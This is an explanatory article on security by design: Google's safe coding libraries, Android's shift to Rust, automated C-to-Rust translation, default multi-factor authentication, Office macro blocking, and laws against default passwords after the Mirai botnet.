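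Some programs do need the old, risky functions. At Google, an automatic check blocks any new use of them until a team of experts has reviewed the module and added it to a list of exceptions. When the check blocks a use, the error message directs the programmer to the safe alternative. Kern reports that a small team maintains these libraries and checks, which serve thousands of developers. That ratio depends on Google's size, and a company with ten programmers would have to rely on libraries that others maintain.

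According to Kern, nobody has reported an SQL injection flaw in more than a decade in the hundreds of applications that use the safe database functions. Hundreds of web applications on the hardened frameworks have together averaged less than one cross-site scripting report a year, and Google Photos has never had one. Like Microsoft's bulletin counts, these figures leave out flaws that nobody reported. But the type rules give an independent reason to believe them, because anyone can inspect the rules and see why the usual mistake no longer compiles.

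The rules have gaps. A determined programmer could take a visitor's text apart, look up each character in a table of approved characters, and assemble a "trusted" command from the pieces. Kern accepts this because the method is meant to help well-intentioned developers, and such code would look obviously wrong to a reviewer. The method also can't catch errors in a program's logic. If the bank's programmer forgets to check who is logged in, a correctly built query will still show Ana's balance to a stranger.

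### Why Google left most old code alone

Google could redesign a database function and make its programmers switch, but it could not easily replace the many millions of lines of C and C++ in Android. Around 2019, the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages, including Java, Kotlin and Rust, and left most of the old code in place. Google (2024) explained why this approach reduces risk faster than one might expect.

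Let N be the number of memory-safety flaws in a body of code. Programmers add r new flaws a year, and people find and fix a fixed fraction λ of the existing ones each year. The number then changes at the rate

dN/dt = r − λN

If r and λ stay constant, N settles at r/λ, the level at which people fix flaws as fast as programmers add them. Starting from N₀, the number after t years is

N(t) = r/λ + (N₀ − r/λ)e^(−λt)

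Google's simulation uses an assumed average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, so λ is 1/2.5, or 0.4 a year. If programmers add 200 flaws a year, N settles at 200/0.4 = 500. If they then write nearly all new code in Rust and r immediately falls to 20, N settles at 20/0.4 = 50, even if they rewrite none of the old code.

| Years after the change | Flaws remaining | Flaws found per year, at that point |
|---|---|---|
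| 0 | 500 | 200 |
| 1 | 352 | 141 |
| 2 | 252 | 101 |
| 5 | 111 | 44 |
| 10 | 58 | 23 |

Hiring more bug-hunters instead would leave r at 200. If they doubled λ to 0.8, N would settle at 250, which is a real improvement. But they would still have to find and fix 200 flaws every year, and customers would still have to install the patches.

By the same arithmetic, rewriting old code is a poor use of time on average. After five years, e^(−0.4 × 5), or about 14 per cent, of the original flaws remain, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Rewriting a thousand five-year-old lines in Rust therefore eliminates about a seventh as many flaws as writing a thousand new lines in Rust instead of C++. Google gives the same figure of 7.4, and a lower one of 3.4 based on a 2022 study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues. The lower figure implies an average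 flaw lifetime of about four years, and so a slower decline.

For simplicity, the model gives every flaw the same chance of discovery each year, however old or obscure, although people probably find the easy ones first. It also assumes that repairs don't introduce new flaws. My example drops r all at once, whereas Google's simulation spreads the change over ten years, in a codebase that doubles in size every six years. Even so, the number of flaws in the simulation fell while the amount of memory-unsafe code was still growing.

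The assumption about search effort matters most. If researchers lose interest in old C++, they will report fewer flaws, and the code will look safer even though it isn't. If AI tools make old flaws easier to find, reports will rise for a while, and fewer flaws will remain as long as the maker fixes those the tools find. Attackers can use such tools too, so a flaw that might have stayed hidden for ten years under the old value of λ becomes more dangerous.

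An average is also weak evidence about any particular piece of old code. A ten-year-old image parser that opens untrusted files may be worth replacing even if it has few flaws left. Google has made such exceptions in its Chromium browser project, where it replaced the parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON (a common data format) with versions in Rust.

### Android's record from 2019 to 2025

According to Google, memory-safety flaws fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. Google puts the industry norm at about 70 per cent. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the share had fallen below 20 per cent for the first time. Google does not appear to have published figures for 2026.

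A share can fall just because other kinds of flaw become more common, so the counts are more useful. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives 223 memory-safety flaws for 2019. Google had counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year, and The Hacker News (2025) later put the 2024 total at fewer than 50. The count rose slightly in 2023, however, which Google attributes to an unusually high number of vulnerability reports that year.

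If the shares and the counts cover the same flaws, Android's 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 were 76 per cent of the total, leaving about 70 of other kinds. On the same basis, the 36 in 2024 were 24 per cent, leaving about 114 others. The total roughly halved, but the number of other flaws rose, perhaps because the code had grown or researchers had turned their attention to them.

Android's memory-safety flaws fell faster than the change of language alone would explain under Google's own assumptions. If Android's programmers had stopped adding such flaws in 2019, an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years would have cut the count from 223 to about 30 by 2024. But they were still adding them, and Vander Stoep's data show that Google's own Android developers added far more C++ than Rust from 2020 to 2022, with the amounts becoming equal only in 2024. Google says the results were better than its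 simulation, and suggests that its parallel work on making the old code safer may have helped. The new languages probably account for much of the fall, but these counts don't show how much came from the other work.

Google publishes Android's flaws in regular security bulletins, so outsiders can check part of this record, but Vander Stoep's other claims rest on Google's internal data.

Google reports that its Rust code in Android has more than 1,000 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code. It had found one such flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. Google's "more than 1000x" leaves some margin, since the ratio is about 5,000 and would still be about 1,000 with four more Rust flaws.

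The comparison is biased towards Rust in one respect, because researchers have had less time to study the newer code. Under the decay model, with an average lifetime of 2.5 years, people find roughly 55 per cent of flaws within two years. If the Rust code is about two years old, including the flaws still hidden might double the figure of 0.2, which is a small correction next to a factor of 1,000. The historical C and C++ figure may also include code from before Google had its present testing tools, so new C++ might do better than 1,000 per million. Even if the historical figure were ten times too high for new C++, the difference would still be very large.

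The single flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in `unsafe` code in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that reads images. Google found and fixed it before the code reached a public release. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, had also placed inaccessible memory next to the overflowing buffer, so the overflow would have crashed the program without giving an attacker control. The crash helped Google find the flaw, but the crash reports did not clearly show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response. Not all of Google's partners use Scudo on their phones, and Google is still working to make it mandatory.

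About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is inside `unsafe` blocks. Even if the one flaw is counted against these lines alone, the rate is 5 per million lines, which is still 200 times lower than for C and C++. Vander Stoep suggests some likely reasons: `unsafe` leaves most of Rust's checks switched on, programmers confine it to small modules, and reviewers examine it more closely. One flaw is too little data to show how much each contributes.

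Vander Stoep also reports that Rust has made development faster. Rust changes take about 25 per cent less time to review than C++ changes and need about 20 per cent fewer revisions. For medium and large changes, the rollback rate is about four times lower. A rollback withdraws a change already in the shared code, usually because it broke something. Google compared changes of similar size by its Android developers, many of whom write both languages.

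Those controls help, but teams chose where to use Rust. Less code depends on a new Rust component than on a fifteen-year-old C++ one, so a change to the new component can break fewer things. Programmers who volunteered for Rust early may also have been better or keener than average, though that explanation weakens as more of them use it. The rollback difference persisted as Rust use grew, and I expect some of it would remain in a fairer test. The difference matters commercially because the usual objection to security work is that it delays products.

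Memory-safe software can still fail in many ways. In 2023, Microsoft's mail service accepted an access token signed with the wrong kind of key, and a Rust compiler would have accepted the faulty code. Wallach (2026) notes in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* that a Rust program stops abruptly if it tries to use a missing value, and that this led to an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025. Rust also doesn't prevent attacks such as Spectre, which extract secrets by exploiting how a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed.

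### The cost of old C and C++

Google could wait for the number of flaws in Android's old code to fall because it was writing a lot of new code and had the staff to keep repairing the old. Many projects have neither advantage. Hurley (2024) cites a report by several countries' agencies which found that 52 per cent of 172 critical open-source projects contained memory-unsafe code. Where development has slowed, writing new code in Rust changes little, and the number of old flaws keeps falling only if somebody still searches the old code for them.

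Wallach, who manages a translation programme at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), quotes an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. At that price, a modest library of 20,000 lines would cost $20 million to rewrite, far more than most open-source projects will ever have.

Google is trying to make Rust work smoothly alongside C++ so that a team can replace one component at a time. It gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for this work in 2024. The approach suits Android, but each boundary between the languages needs `unsafe` code, and the remaining C++ keeps its flaws.

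### Automated translation to Rust

DARPA's *TRACTOR* describes a programme to translate C automatically into Rust of the quality that a skilled Rust developer would write. Six teams began work in June 2025. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one of them, formed by four universities, received $5 million.

An existing tool, C2Rust, translates C into Rust mechanically, but it follows the structure of the C program so closely that it keeps the unsafe operations. *ORBIT* (2026), which presents a rival system built on AI agents, measured C2Rust's output on 15 programs and found that nearly 70 per cent of the lines were `unsafe`. In ORBIT's own translations of 24 programs, the figure was about 0.1 per cent, and 22 of the 24 translations passed their tests.

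Large language models can produce much more natural Rust, but they can also change what a program does. Wallach shows a short C program that checks a password. It copies the user's input into eight bytes of memory, and a longer input can overwrite the variable that records whether the password was right. An exact translation would preserve this hole. Google's Gemini model produced a clean version without it, a desirable change that makes the program behave differently for some inputs.

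A translator of C code has to keep the behaviour users rely on while removing what attackers exploit, and often nobody has documented the difference. Old programs may have few tests, and the code may be the only specification. Wallach says that producing evidence that the new code is equivalent to the old is harder than the translation, since DARPA has to persuade a team to abandon C code that works.

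MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the DARPA teams' tools. A translation counts as correct if it gives the same results as the C program on a set of test inputs, some of which the laboratory keeps hidden (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026, *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*). The automatic scoring skips inputs known to trigger undefined behaviour, the category that includes memory errors. A good score therefore shows that a tool preserves normal behaviour, but the laboratory has to judge separately how the translation handles memory errors, which are the reason for translating the code.

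*ORBIT* reports that, in the laboratory's evaluation, the six teams passed an average of 82.2 per cent on the first set of 150 test programs. Their results ranged from 48.0 to 98.7 per cent. The programs are small, and Wallach said in 2026 that it was too early to call any team a winner. By September the laboratory had released a second set and three larger projects.

A low count of `unsafe` operations can also mislead. Okhravi and colleagues describe a team whose tool produced a safe version of a function, plus an `unsafe` wrapper meant to let C programs call it. The wrapper performed the function's task itself and never called the safe version.

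Outside DARPA's programme, researchers have translated larger programs. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces a program to a trivial core, translates that core, then restores the program's features one by one, with tests at every stage. For a JavaScript interpreter, which runs JavaScript code, the core could do little more than print "hello".

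Wang and colleagues translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Each translation took between 28 and 90 hours, cost between $460 and $1,780, and needed at most 11 short interventions by a person. Even the highest cost divided by the length of the shortest program is 30 cents a line, compared with $1,000 in Wallach's estimate. To test security, they put 20 old vulnerabilities back into the JavaScript interpreter before translating it, and found that the Rust version no longer had the memory-related ones.

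All six cheap translations passed every test the system had worked with, but only 62 to 92 per cent of the tests it had not been given. Most also ran about 1.3 to 1.5 times slower than the originals. A company would still have to find and repair the remaining differences before replacing the C version, and the 30 cents does not include that work.

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) shows how easily such differences escape notice. The study ran the published output of eleven translators beside the original C on new inputs, ignoring any difference that arose only where the C program's behaviour was undefined. It found 160 defects, with at least one in every translator's output, and 93 of them caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs.

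In one case, a translated version of `tail`, a standard tool that prints the end of a file, printed the last three lines when the user asked for the last three bytes. In another, a function that should return 15 returned 9, although it had passed two automatic checks. One of those checks contained a comparison that could never run. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations, and for 81 of them the released check had never compared the original and translated programs on an input that would reveal the defect.

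Hassnain's count is probably too low. When he planted bugs to measure his tests, they caught only 20 per cent for the translator that produced the faulty `tail`. The defects also differ in kind from those that translation removes. A wrong byte count in `tail` is unlikely to let anyone take over a machine, but the same sort of mistake in code that checks permissions could give someone unauthorised access, and memory safety would not prevent it.

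*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) found that no automated method consistently matched human translators, and that newer methods often introduced problems such as sudden crashes and slower code. For now, automatic translation is best seen as an easily produced first draft that needs thorough testing. Wallach would start with parsers, which handle outside input in almost every program. By his rough estimate, hand-written parsers account for 80 per cent of published vulnerabilities in C and C++. Many parsers also read formats with a public specification, such as PDF or JSON, so a team can test the new version against the specification as well as the old code.

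## Protections switched on by default: second login steps and Office macros

Google's database library protects programmers who have never heard of SQL injection, because the safe function is the only one they can easily use. Default settings can likewise protect people who use finished software, many of whom never turn on a good protection that is already available to them.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, is the best-documented case. The second proof is usually something the account owner has, such as a phone that receives a code or a small security key that plugs into the computer. A criminal who buys a list of leaked passwords still lacks this second proof.

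### How few people turn it on

In May 2022 only about 16.5 per cent of active users of GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, used a second login step, according to GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer*. Among users of npm, GitHub's public library of JavaScript code, the figure was 6.44 per cent. Miller (2025), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, recalls that fewer than 2 per cent of monthly active users had a second login step when Microsoft first offered it to all its Office 365 customers. These rates are old, but they suggest that a protection achieves little when it is optional. The setting is unlikely to have been too technical for GitHub's users, since most of them could write software.

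People also tend to leave a protection on if it is on by default. Microsoft offers organisations that use its cloud services a package of basic protections, including MFA, called "security defaults". It reports that it turned the package on for 20 million customers on free plans and that 94 per cent have kept it, although they can switch it off. Some no doubt wanted the protections, but turning MFA on takes a decision and some work, and in a small firm that may be nobody's job. Weinert (2022), Microsoft's director of identity security at the time, wrote in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that many companies have no IT team, so there is "no one to hear or execute on" advice about MFA.

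### How well a second login step works

The most detailed estimate comes from Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* All six researchers worked for Microsoft and studied accounts that employers and other institutions provide. Microsoft cannot simply count break-ins, because many victims change their password and tell nobody. Meyer and colleagues instead borrowed a method from epidemiology. If a clinic treats 100 drug users, and a survey finds that one drug user in 20 attends the clinic, the area has about 2,000 drug users.

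Specialists reviewed accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Random samples of all accounts showed what share of the break-ins the specialists had seen.

| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins the specialists confirmed | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated break-ins among all accounts | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Estimated risk for one account | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

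The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22 per cent.

Much of that result depends on the multipliers. The figures imply two groups of similar size, about 750 million accounts with MFA and 700 million without, and the specialists confirmed only ten times as many break-ins among accounts without MFA. The rest of the gap comes from the samples, which suggest that the specialists had seen one in 39 break-ins to accounts with MFA, but only one in 466 to accounts without it. If they had seen the same share in both groups, the reduction would be about 91 per cent.

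The organisations also chose for themselves whether to require MFA, so the study cannot separate the effect of MFA from other differences between the two groups. Those that required it in 2022 probably took other precautions too, and would have suffered fewer break-ins anyway. They may also have had more worth stealing and attracted more determined attackers.

Meyer and colleagues ran a second test that largely avoids both problems. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, they found 7,861 that had MFA and that attackers had tried to enter with the password. MFA stopped 98.56 per cent of those attempts, leaving about 113 break-ins. Because every attacker had the right password, the researchers did not need to guess how often a careful organisation comes under attack. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66 per cent of cases and Microsoft's phone app in just under 1 per cent.

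Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that Google had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification, its name for MFA, and that break-ins had fallen by 50 per cent "among those users". Kim does not explain how Google measured the fall. 9to5Google quotes Google as comparing these users with people who were not enrolled, rather than comparing the same people before and after enrolment.

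Automatic enrolment removes the bias that comes from cautious people signing up, but it introduces another. HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) reports that Google began with accounts that were already suitably configured. The owners of those accounts may have been more careful than average.

Google's 50 per cent and Microsoft's 99 per cent could both be right. Google already asked people without two-step verification for extra proof when a login looked suspicious, so its comparison group had some protection. Google's figure may also include break-ins that bypass the login page, such as those by malware on the owner's computer.

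Weinert's figure for security defaults lies between the two. Microsoft introduced the package for new customers in October 2019, and by May 2022 it protected more than 30 million organisations, which experienced 80 per cent less compromise than Microsoft's business customers overall. These groups, too, differ in other ways, since the protected organisations were mostly newer and others had left the group by switching the package off. The package also blocks old login methods that don't support a second proof of identity, so MFA does not account for the whole difference. However, "customers overall" includes the protected organisations, which makes the difference look smaller than it is.

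### Adoption and strength

Suppose multi-factor authentication (MFA) prevents a fraction p of break-ins on accounts that have it, and a fraction a of accounts have it. If accounts with and without MFA would otherwise face the same risk, MFA prevents p × a of all break-ins. For example, if a service with a million accounts would suffer 10,000 break-ins a year without MFA, and MFA prevents 99 per cent of break-ins on accounts that have it, then it prevents 9,900 × a break-ins a year.

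- At 22 per cent adoption, MFA prevents 0.99 × 0.22, or about 22 per cent. The service still has 7,822 break-ins.
- At 90 per cent adoption, it prevents 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89 per cent, and 1,090 break-ins remain.

A stronger second step would barely help the service with low adoption, because even a perfect one would prevent only 22 per cent of account compromises. Text-message codes, the weakest method in Meyer and colleagues' test, would prevent 88.5 per cent if 90 per cent of accounts used them. Software makers should usually choose an adequate protection that is on for everybody over a better one that few people will find.

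The 89 per cent figure is optimistic because attackers adapt. They can concentrate on accounts without MFA or use methods that defeat it. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study in which MFA and similar checks stopped all automated attacks and 96 per cent of mass phishing, but only 76 per cent of attacks aimed at a particular person. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that in the second half of 2025, attackers increasingly telephoned staff to trick them or stole the tokens that keep a person logged in. A stolen token bypasses MFA because the login has already been completed.

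Passkeys close one of these gaps. A passkey is a secret key that stays on the owner's device and works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot collect anything useful. In March 2025 Microsoft began moving more than a billion people to a new sign-in process that uses a passkey by default wherever possible.

### The Snowflake thefts

Snowflake, an American company, stores and analyses data for other companies. Early in 2024 it offered multi-factor authentication (MFA) but let customers decide whether to require it. A group of criminals obtained passwords that malware had stolen from computers outside Snowflake, as SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* describes, and used them to log in to customer accounts that required only a password.

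The US Justice Department counts at least 165 customers whose data the group stole between February and October 2024, according to Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (2026). The targets included Ticketmaster and the retailer Neiman Marcus. Connor Moucka, who pleaded guilty in August 2026, also admitted stealing the call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers. The group collected over $2.5 million in ransoms. *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one of Moucka's accomplices, a former US soldier, was sentenced to 70 months the month after Moucka's plea.

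The security firm Mandiant, which investigated the thefts for Snowflake, found that at least 79.7 per cent of the accounts the thieves used had previously had login details exposed, according to TechTarget. Those details still worked, which means the customers had not changed them.

The case supports the joint guidance in holding makers responsible for their customers' security. The customers could have changed their passwords and required MFA, but when 165 organisations suffer from the same omission, changing the default is a more promising remedy than advising each of them to be more careful.

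Snowflake then moved from an option to a requirement, in stages:

- In July 2024 it signed the US government's voluntary pledge, which includes a goal on MFA. In October it made MFA the default for password logins in new accounts.
- By the end of that year Snowflake had announced that it would block all password-only logins by November 2025. Cybersecurity Dive listed three phases, starting in April.
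- During 2025 it withdrew its first compulsory change for Snowsight, its web interface, and later replaced it with another that had the same purpose.
- Between September 2025 and January 2026 it scheduled compulsory MFA for everyone who logs in to Snowsight with a password. People could still use a password alone from other programs, such as those that draw business charts.
- In October 2025 it moved the final deadline from August to October 2026, because customers had found the original milestones too complex, according to Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*.
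- In February 2026 it began releasing a tool that finds users without strong logins and lets administrators extend their deadlines.
- From May to July 2026 it scheduled the requirement for new users of any program, and from August to October for all remaining users. Trial accounts and "reader" accounts, through which customers share data with outsiders, stayed exempt.

The final deadline was eleven months later than the one Snowflake first announced, and about two and a half years after the thefts began. The delay had a technical cause as well as a commercial one. Many of the users that log in to Snowflake are programs, such as a nightly job that copies sales figures, and a program has no phone to receive a code. Someone has to find every such program and change it to use a different method, such as a secret key that proves its identity without sending a password.

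Keboola, which runs data-processing jobs on Snowflake for its customers, had to manage this in September 2026. Keboola's *Action Required* (2026) warned that any job still using a password would start to fail. Keboola had postponed the change from August so that jobs would not break while its customers were on holiday. For convenience, one of its tools had been creating password-based program accounts by default, and every customer who had accepted that default now had extra work. Keboola admitted that these accounts were "easy to overlook".

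### GitHub's requirement and its cost

In May 2022 GitHub announced that everyone who contributed code would need MFA by the end of 2023. It acted because attackers had taken over accounts without MFA and altered npm packages, which other people's software then used. A programmer who neglects MFA therefore endangers other people as well as themselves, which strengthens the case for making it compulsory.

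GitHub spent much of the intervening time redesigning its login and recovery pages. In March 2023 it began requiring a second login step for selected groups, including administrators, people who had published software releases, and contributors to about four million of the most important projects. According to GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022), the company planned to measure how many people in each group enrolled, got locked out or asked for help, and to use the results to decide the size of the next group.

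GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95 per cent of the contributors who were required in 2023 to add a second login step had done so by April 2024. Among all active contributors, many of whom GitHub had not yet asked to add one, the number with a second login step rose by 54 per cent.

Support requests fell after GitHub required a second login step, its security chief, Mike Hanley, told IT Brew for *GitHub convinced 95% of code contributors to opt into 2FA* (2024). Requests about second login steps fell by a third, and account-recovery requests that needed substantial work by staff fell by 54 per cent. People usually fear that such a requirement will lock users out and overwhelm support staff, and GitHub had expected to need more of them.

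GitHub attributes this to its preparations. It sent reminders before each deadline so that people would not first learn of the requirement when they failed to log in. It encouraged them to register more than one method, so someone who lost a phone might still have a security key. If people were locked out, an automated form collected evidence of their identity before staff reviewed the request.

GitHub also asked each person to test their setup after 28 days, which it says helped 25 per cent of users fix a mistake or replace a method they had lost. If so, a maker that simply switched on the requirement could expect many more lockouts than GitHub had.

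All of these figures come from GitHub, which does not report how many people permanently lost their accounts or what the redesign cost. It also gives no count of account takeovers before and after the requirement, so its results are evidence that a requirement can achieve high adoption with tolerable drawbacks, but not that adoption prevents break-ins.

### Office macros

A macro is a small program inside a document. It can do routine work, such as filling in invoices in Excel, but it can also install malicious software. For years, Microsoft's Office programs disabled macros in files from the internet and showed a warning with an "Enable content" button. A criminal who emailed a fake invoice only had to convince the recipient that they had to click the button to read it.

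Macros were already off by default, but users could turn them on with a single click, and an attacker could write instructions telling them to do so. Dustin Childs, of the security firm Trend Micro, told TechTarget in *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* that history had shown users will click on any warning.

On 7 February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the button that let users enable macros in Office files from the internet. Windows attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to files that arrive from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that Office now checks for this label and blocks the macros unless an exception applies, such as when the file comes from a publisher the organisation trusts. To run them anyway, the user has to open the file's properties and tick the "Unblock" box. Organisations could already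 block these macros themselves, and Microsoft recommended it. The new default extended the block to those that had not.

The block reached users of a preview version in April and the main version of Office in June. Microsoft withdrew it from the main version in early July, and a company representative apologised for starting the withdrawal before announcing it, according to The Stack. Microsoft cited "user feedback" and called the withdrawal temporary, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Reverses Office Macro Blocking Decision* (2022).

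Some legitimate work depended on macros, and the block could also stop a company's own files, for instance if staff opened them from a shared drive using its IP address. But security experts strongly criticized the withdrawal of the block, The Record reported.

Microsoft announced the block's return on 20 July. In a notice added to *Helping users stay safe*, its original announcement, the company said it had reviewed the feedback and updated its instructions for users and administrators (Kellie_msft, 2022). The instructions explain how to relax the block for a single file, a network folder or a trusted publisher, and warn about the broader exceptions. Microsoft might have avoided some of the complaints if the instructions had been clear in June. The last group of business customers received the block in January 2023.

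Proofpoint, a security firm that scans email for other organisations, found that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly reported that attack campaigns using VBA macros, the main kind, fell from just under 70 in the first month to about 21 in the last.

Most Office users did not have the block during that period, so it cannot have caused the fall directly. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* attributes the change to attackers responding to Microsoft's announcements, including an earlier one about an older type of Excel macro. That is plausible, since criminals have reason to replace a method before it stops working. But the monthly counts are small, and a single large group could change them noticeably. The later data are more convincing. Proofpoint counted almost 700 campaigns with VBA macros in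 2021. In early 2023, with the block in place, macros had "barely made an appearance" in its records, according to CyberScoop.

Attackers switched to other file types. While macro attacks fell by two-thirds, campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175 per cent. A container, such as an ISO or RAR file, holds other files. Windows put the Mark of the Web on the container, but not necessarily on a document inside it, so Office might not recognise that the document came from the internet. A shortcut could start a malicious program without using Office.

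These methods did not last either. IBM found that ISO files dropped to 3 per cent of container attacks in 2023, probably because email filters had begun detecting them. Early that year, several groups hid malicious files inside documents for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. IBM saw very little of this after March and thinks this is probably because Microsoft began blocking dangerous types of embedded files in April.

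Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* reports that by then attackers no longer shared one dependable method. Repeatedly finding new methods takes time, and smaller groups often wait to copy more capable ones. However, Proofpoint's figures count attempted attacks and do not show how many fewer people had their computers infected.

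## Laws against default passwords in connected devices

Microsoft and Snowflake could change a default years after a customer signed up, because they still ran the service. The maker of a cheap camera often has no connection to it after it leaves the factory, so the default password may remain for the life of the camera. In 2016 the malicious program Mirai used default passwords to take over hundreds of thousands of devices. California and the United Kingdom later passed laws against such passwords.

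### How Mirai spread

Mirai built a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that obey an attacker. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, worked out its method from its published source code and tracked its growth through traffic that reached 4.7 million monitored internet addresses. Each infected device helped to infect others:

1. It picked internet addresses at random and checked whether a machine there answered on Telnet, an old service for typing commands into a distant computer.
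2. If one answered, it tried ten pairs of usernames and passwords, chosen at random from a list of 62.
3. If a pair worked, it sent the address and the login to a server that the attacker ran.
4. A separate program then logged in, identified the processor and installed the matching version of Mirai.
5. The new copy deleted its own file, shut down the remote-login services so that rival malware couldn't get in, and began scanning while it waited for orders.

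The list held factory passwords such as "123456" for one brand of camera and "xc3511" for a video recorder. If each visit tried ten of the list's 62 pairs, and every pair was equally likely to come up, a device that used one of them had a 16 per cent chance of infection on each visit and about a 90 per cent chance after 13 visits. A different password of eight random letters for each device would have stopped this, because there are about 209 billion (26⁸) such passwords and ten guesses a visit would almost never find the right one.

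Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in 20 hours. It doubled roughly every 75 minutes, more slowly than the Code Red worm of 2001, and levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. In late November 2016 it briefly reached 600,000, after someone added an attack that needed no password and exploited a flaw in home routers' remote-management software.

Its operators used the devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target more traffic than it can handle. In September 2016 one attack on Krebs on Security, a journalist's website, exceeded 600 gigabits per second. Others hit the French hosting company OVH and the American company Dyn, which ran part of the internet's address directory for many large websites.

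The owners of the devices had little reason to notice the infection. Their cameras still worked, and scanning used less than 250 bytes per second on most infected devices. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could be reinfected through the same password. On some models, the owner could not change the Telnet password. The makers had already been paid, and most of the victims were not their customers. At the time of the attack on Krebs on Security, 41.5 per cent of the infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. Because the attacks mostly harmed other people, neither buyers nor makers had much reason to pay for better security.

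### From a voluntary code to a law

California passed the first of these laws in 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2020. It requires connected devices to have "reasonable" security features suited to what they do and the information they hold. If people can log in to a device from outside the home network, its maker can meet this standard by giving every unit a different password or making the owner set a new one before first use. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law.

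The UK government began with a voluntary code in 2018, which had 13 guidelines. The European standards body ETSI turned them into a technical specification in 2019 and a full standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020, as DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024) recounts. (DSIT was the government's science and technology department, and IoT stands for "Internet of Things", meaning connected devices.)

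Makers were slow to follow the code. One of its guidelines was to give security researchers a way to report flaws, and the consultancy Copper Horse checks each year whether makers of popular devices do so. The share that did rose from 9.7 per cent in 2018 to 21.6 per cent in 2021, the year the government introduced its bill, according to *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026).

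The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act became law in 2022, and its security duties took effect on 29 April 2024. There are three:

- Passwords: each device must have its own password or let the user set one. Makers may not use guessable passwords or ones that simply count upwards from unit to unit.
- Reporting flaws: the maker must publish a contact, and state when people who report a problem will get an acknowledgement and further news.
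- Updates: the maker must publish the minimum period for which it will supply security updates. The law does not set a minimum length.

Importers and retailers have duties too. The regulator can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues. But the maker declares its own compliance, and InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* notes that nobody else has to test the product.

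Some critics thought the law was too narrow because it adopted only three of the 13 guidelines. According to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure*, the consumer group Which? wanted the law to cover online marketplaces and set minimum support periods for different types of product. The law left out guidelines on closing services a device doesn't need, which would have covered Telnet on most cameras, and on checking the data a device receives, among others.

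Other governments have followed. MinterEllison's *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices* reports that Australia made its standards for smart devices compulsory on 4 March 2026. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes much wider duties.

### How makers responded

Just before the UK duties took effect, DSIT's researchers surveyed makers by telephone. Of the 33 that took part, 17 said all their products met the password rule, 19 said all met the contact rule, and nine said all met the update rule. Six said the password rule did not apply to them, so 17 of the remaining 27, or 63 per cent, reported full compliance with it.

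The true rate was probably lower, because some of the 394 makers the researchers had identified refused to take part for fear of revealing that they did not comply. The researchers looked for public evidence on 70 companies and found that 32 met the password rule at least in part and 24 met the contact rule. They could not tell whether 34 of the 70 had published an update period.

Makers told the researchers that the duties were generally simple to meet, except for the update period, which was hard to promise when parts and software came from long supply chains. They complained more about the timing, because the law applied to any product still on sale. Some feared having to scrap stock already in warehouses.

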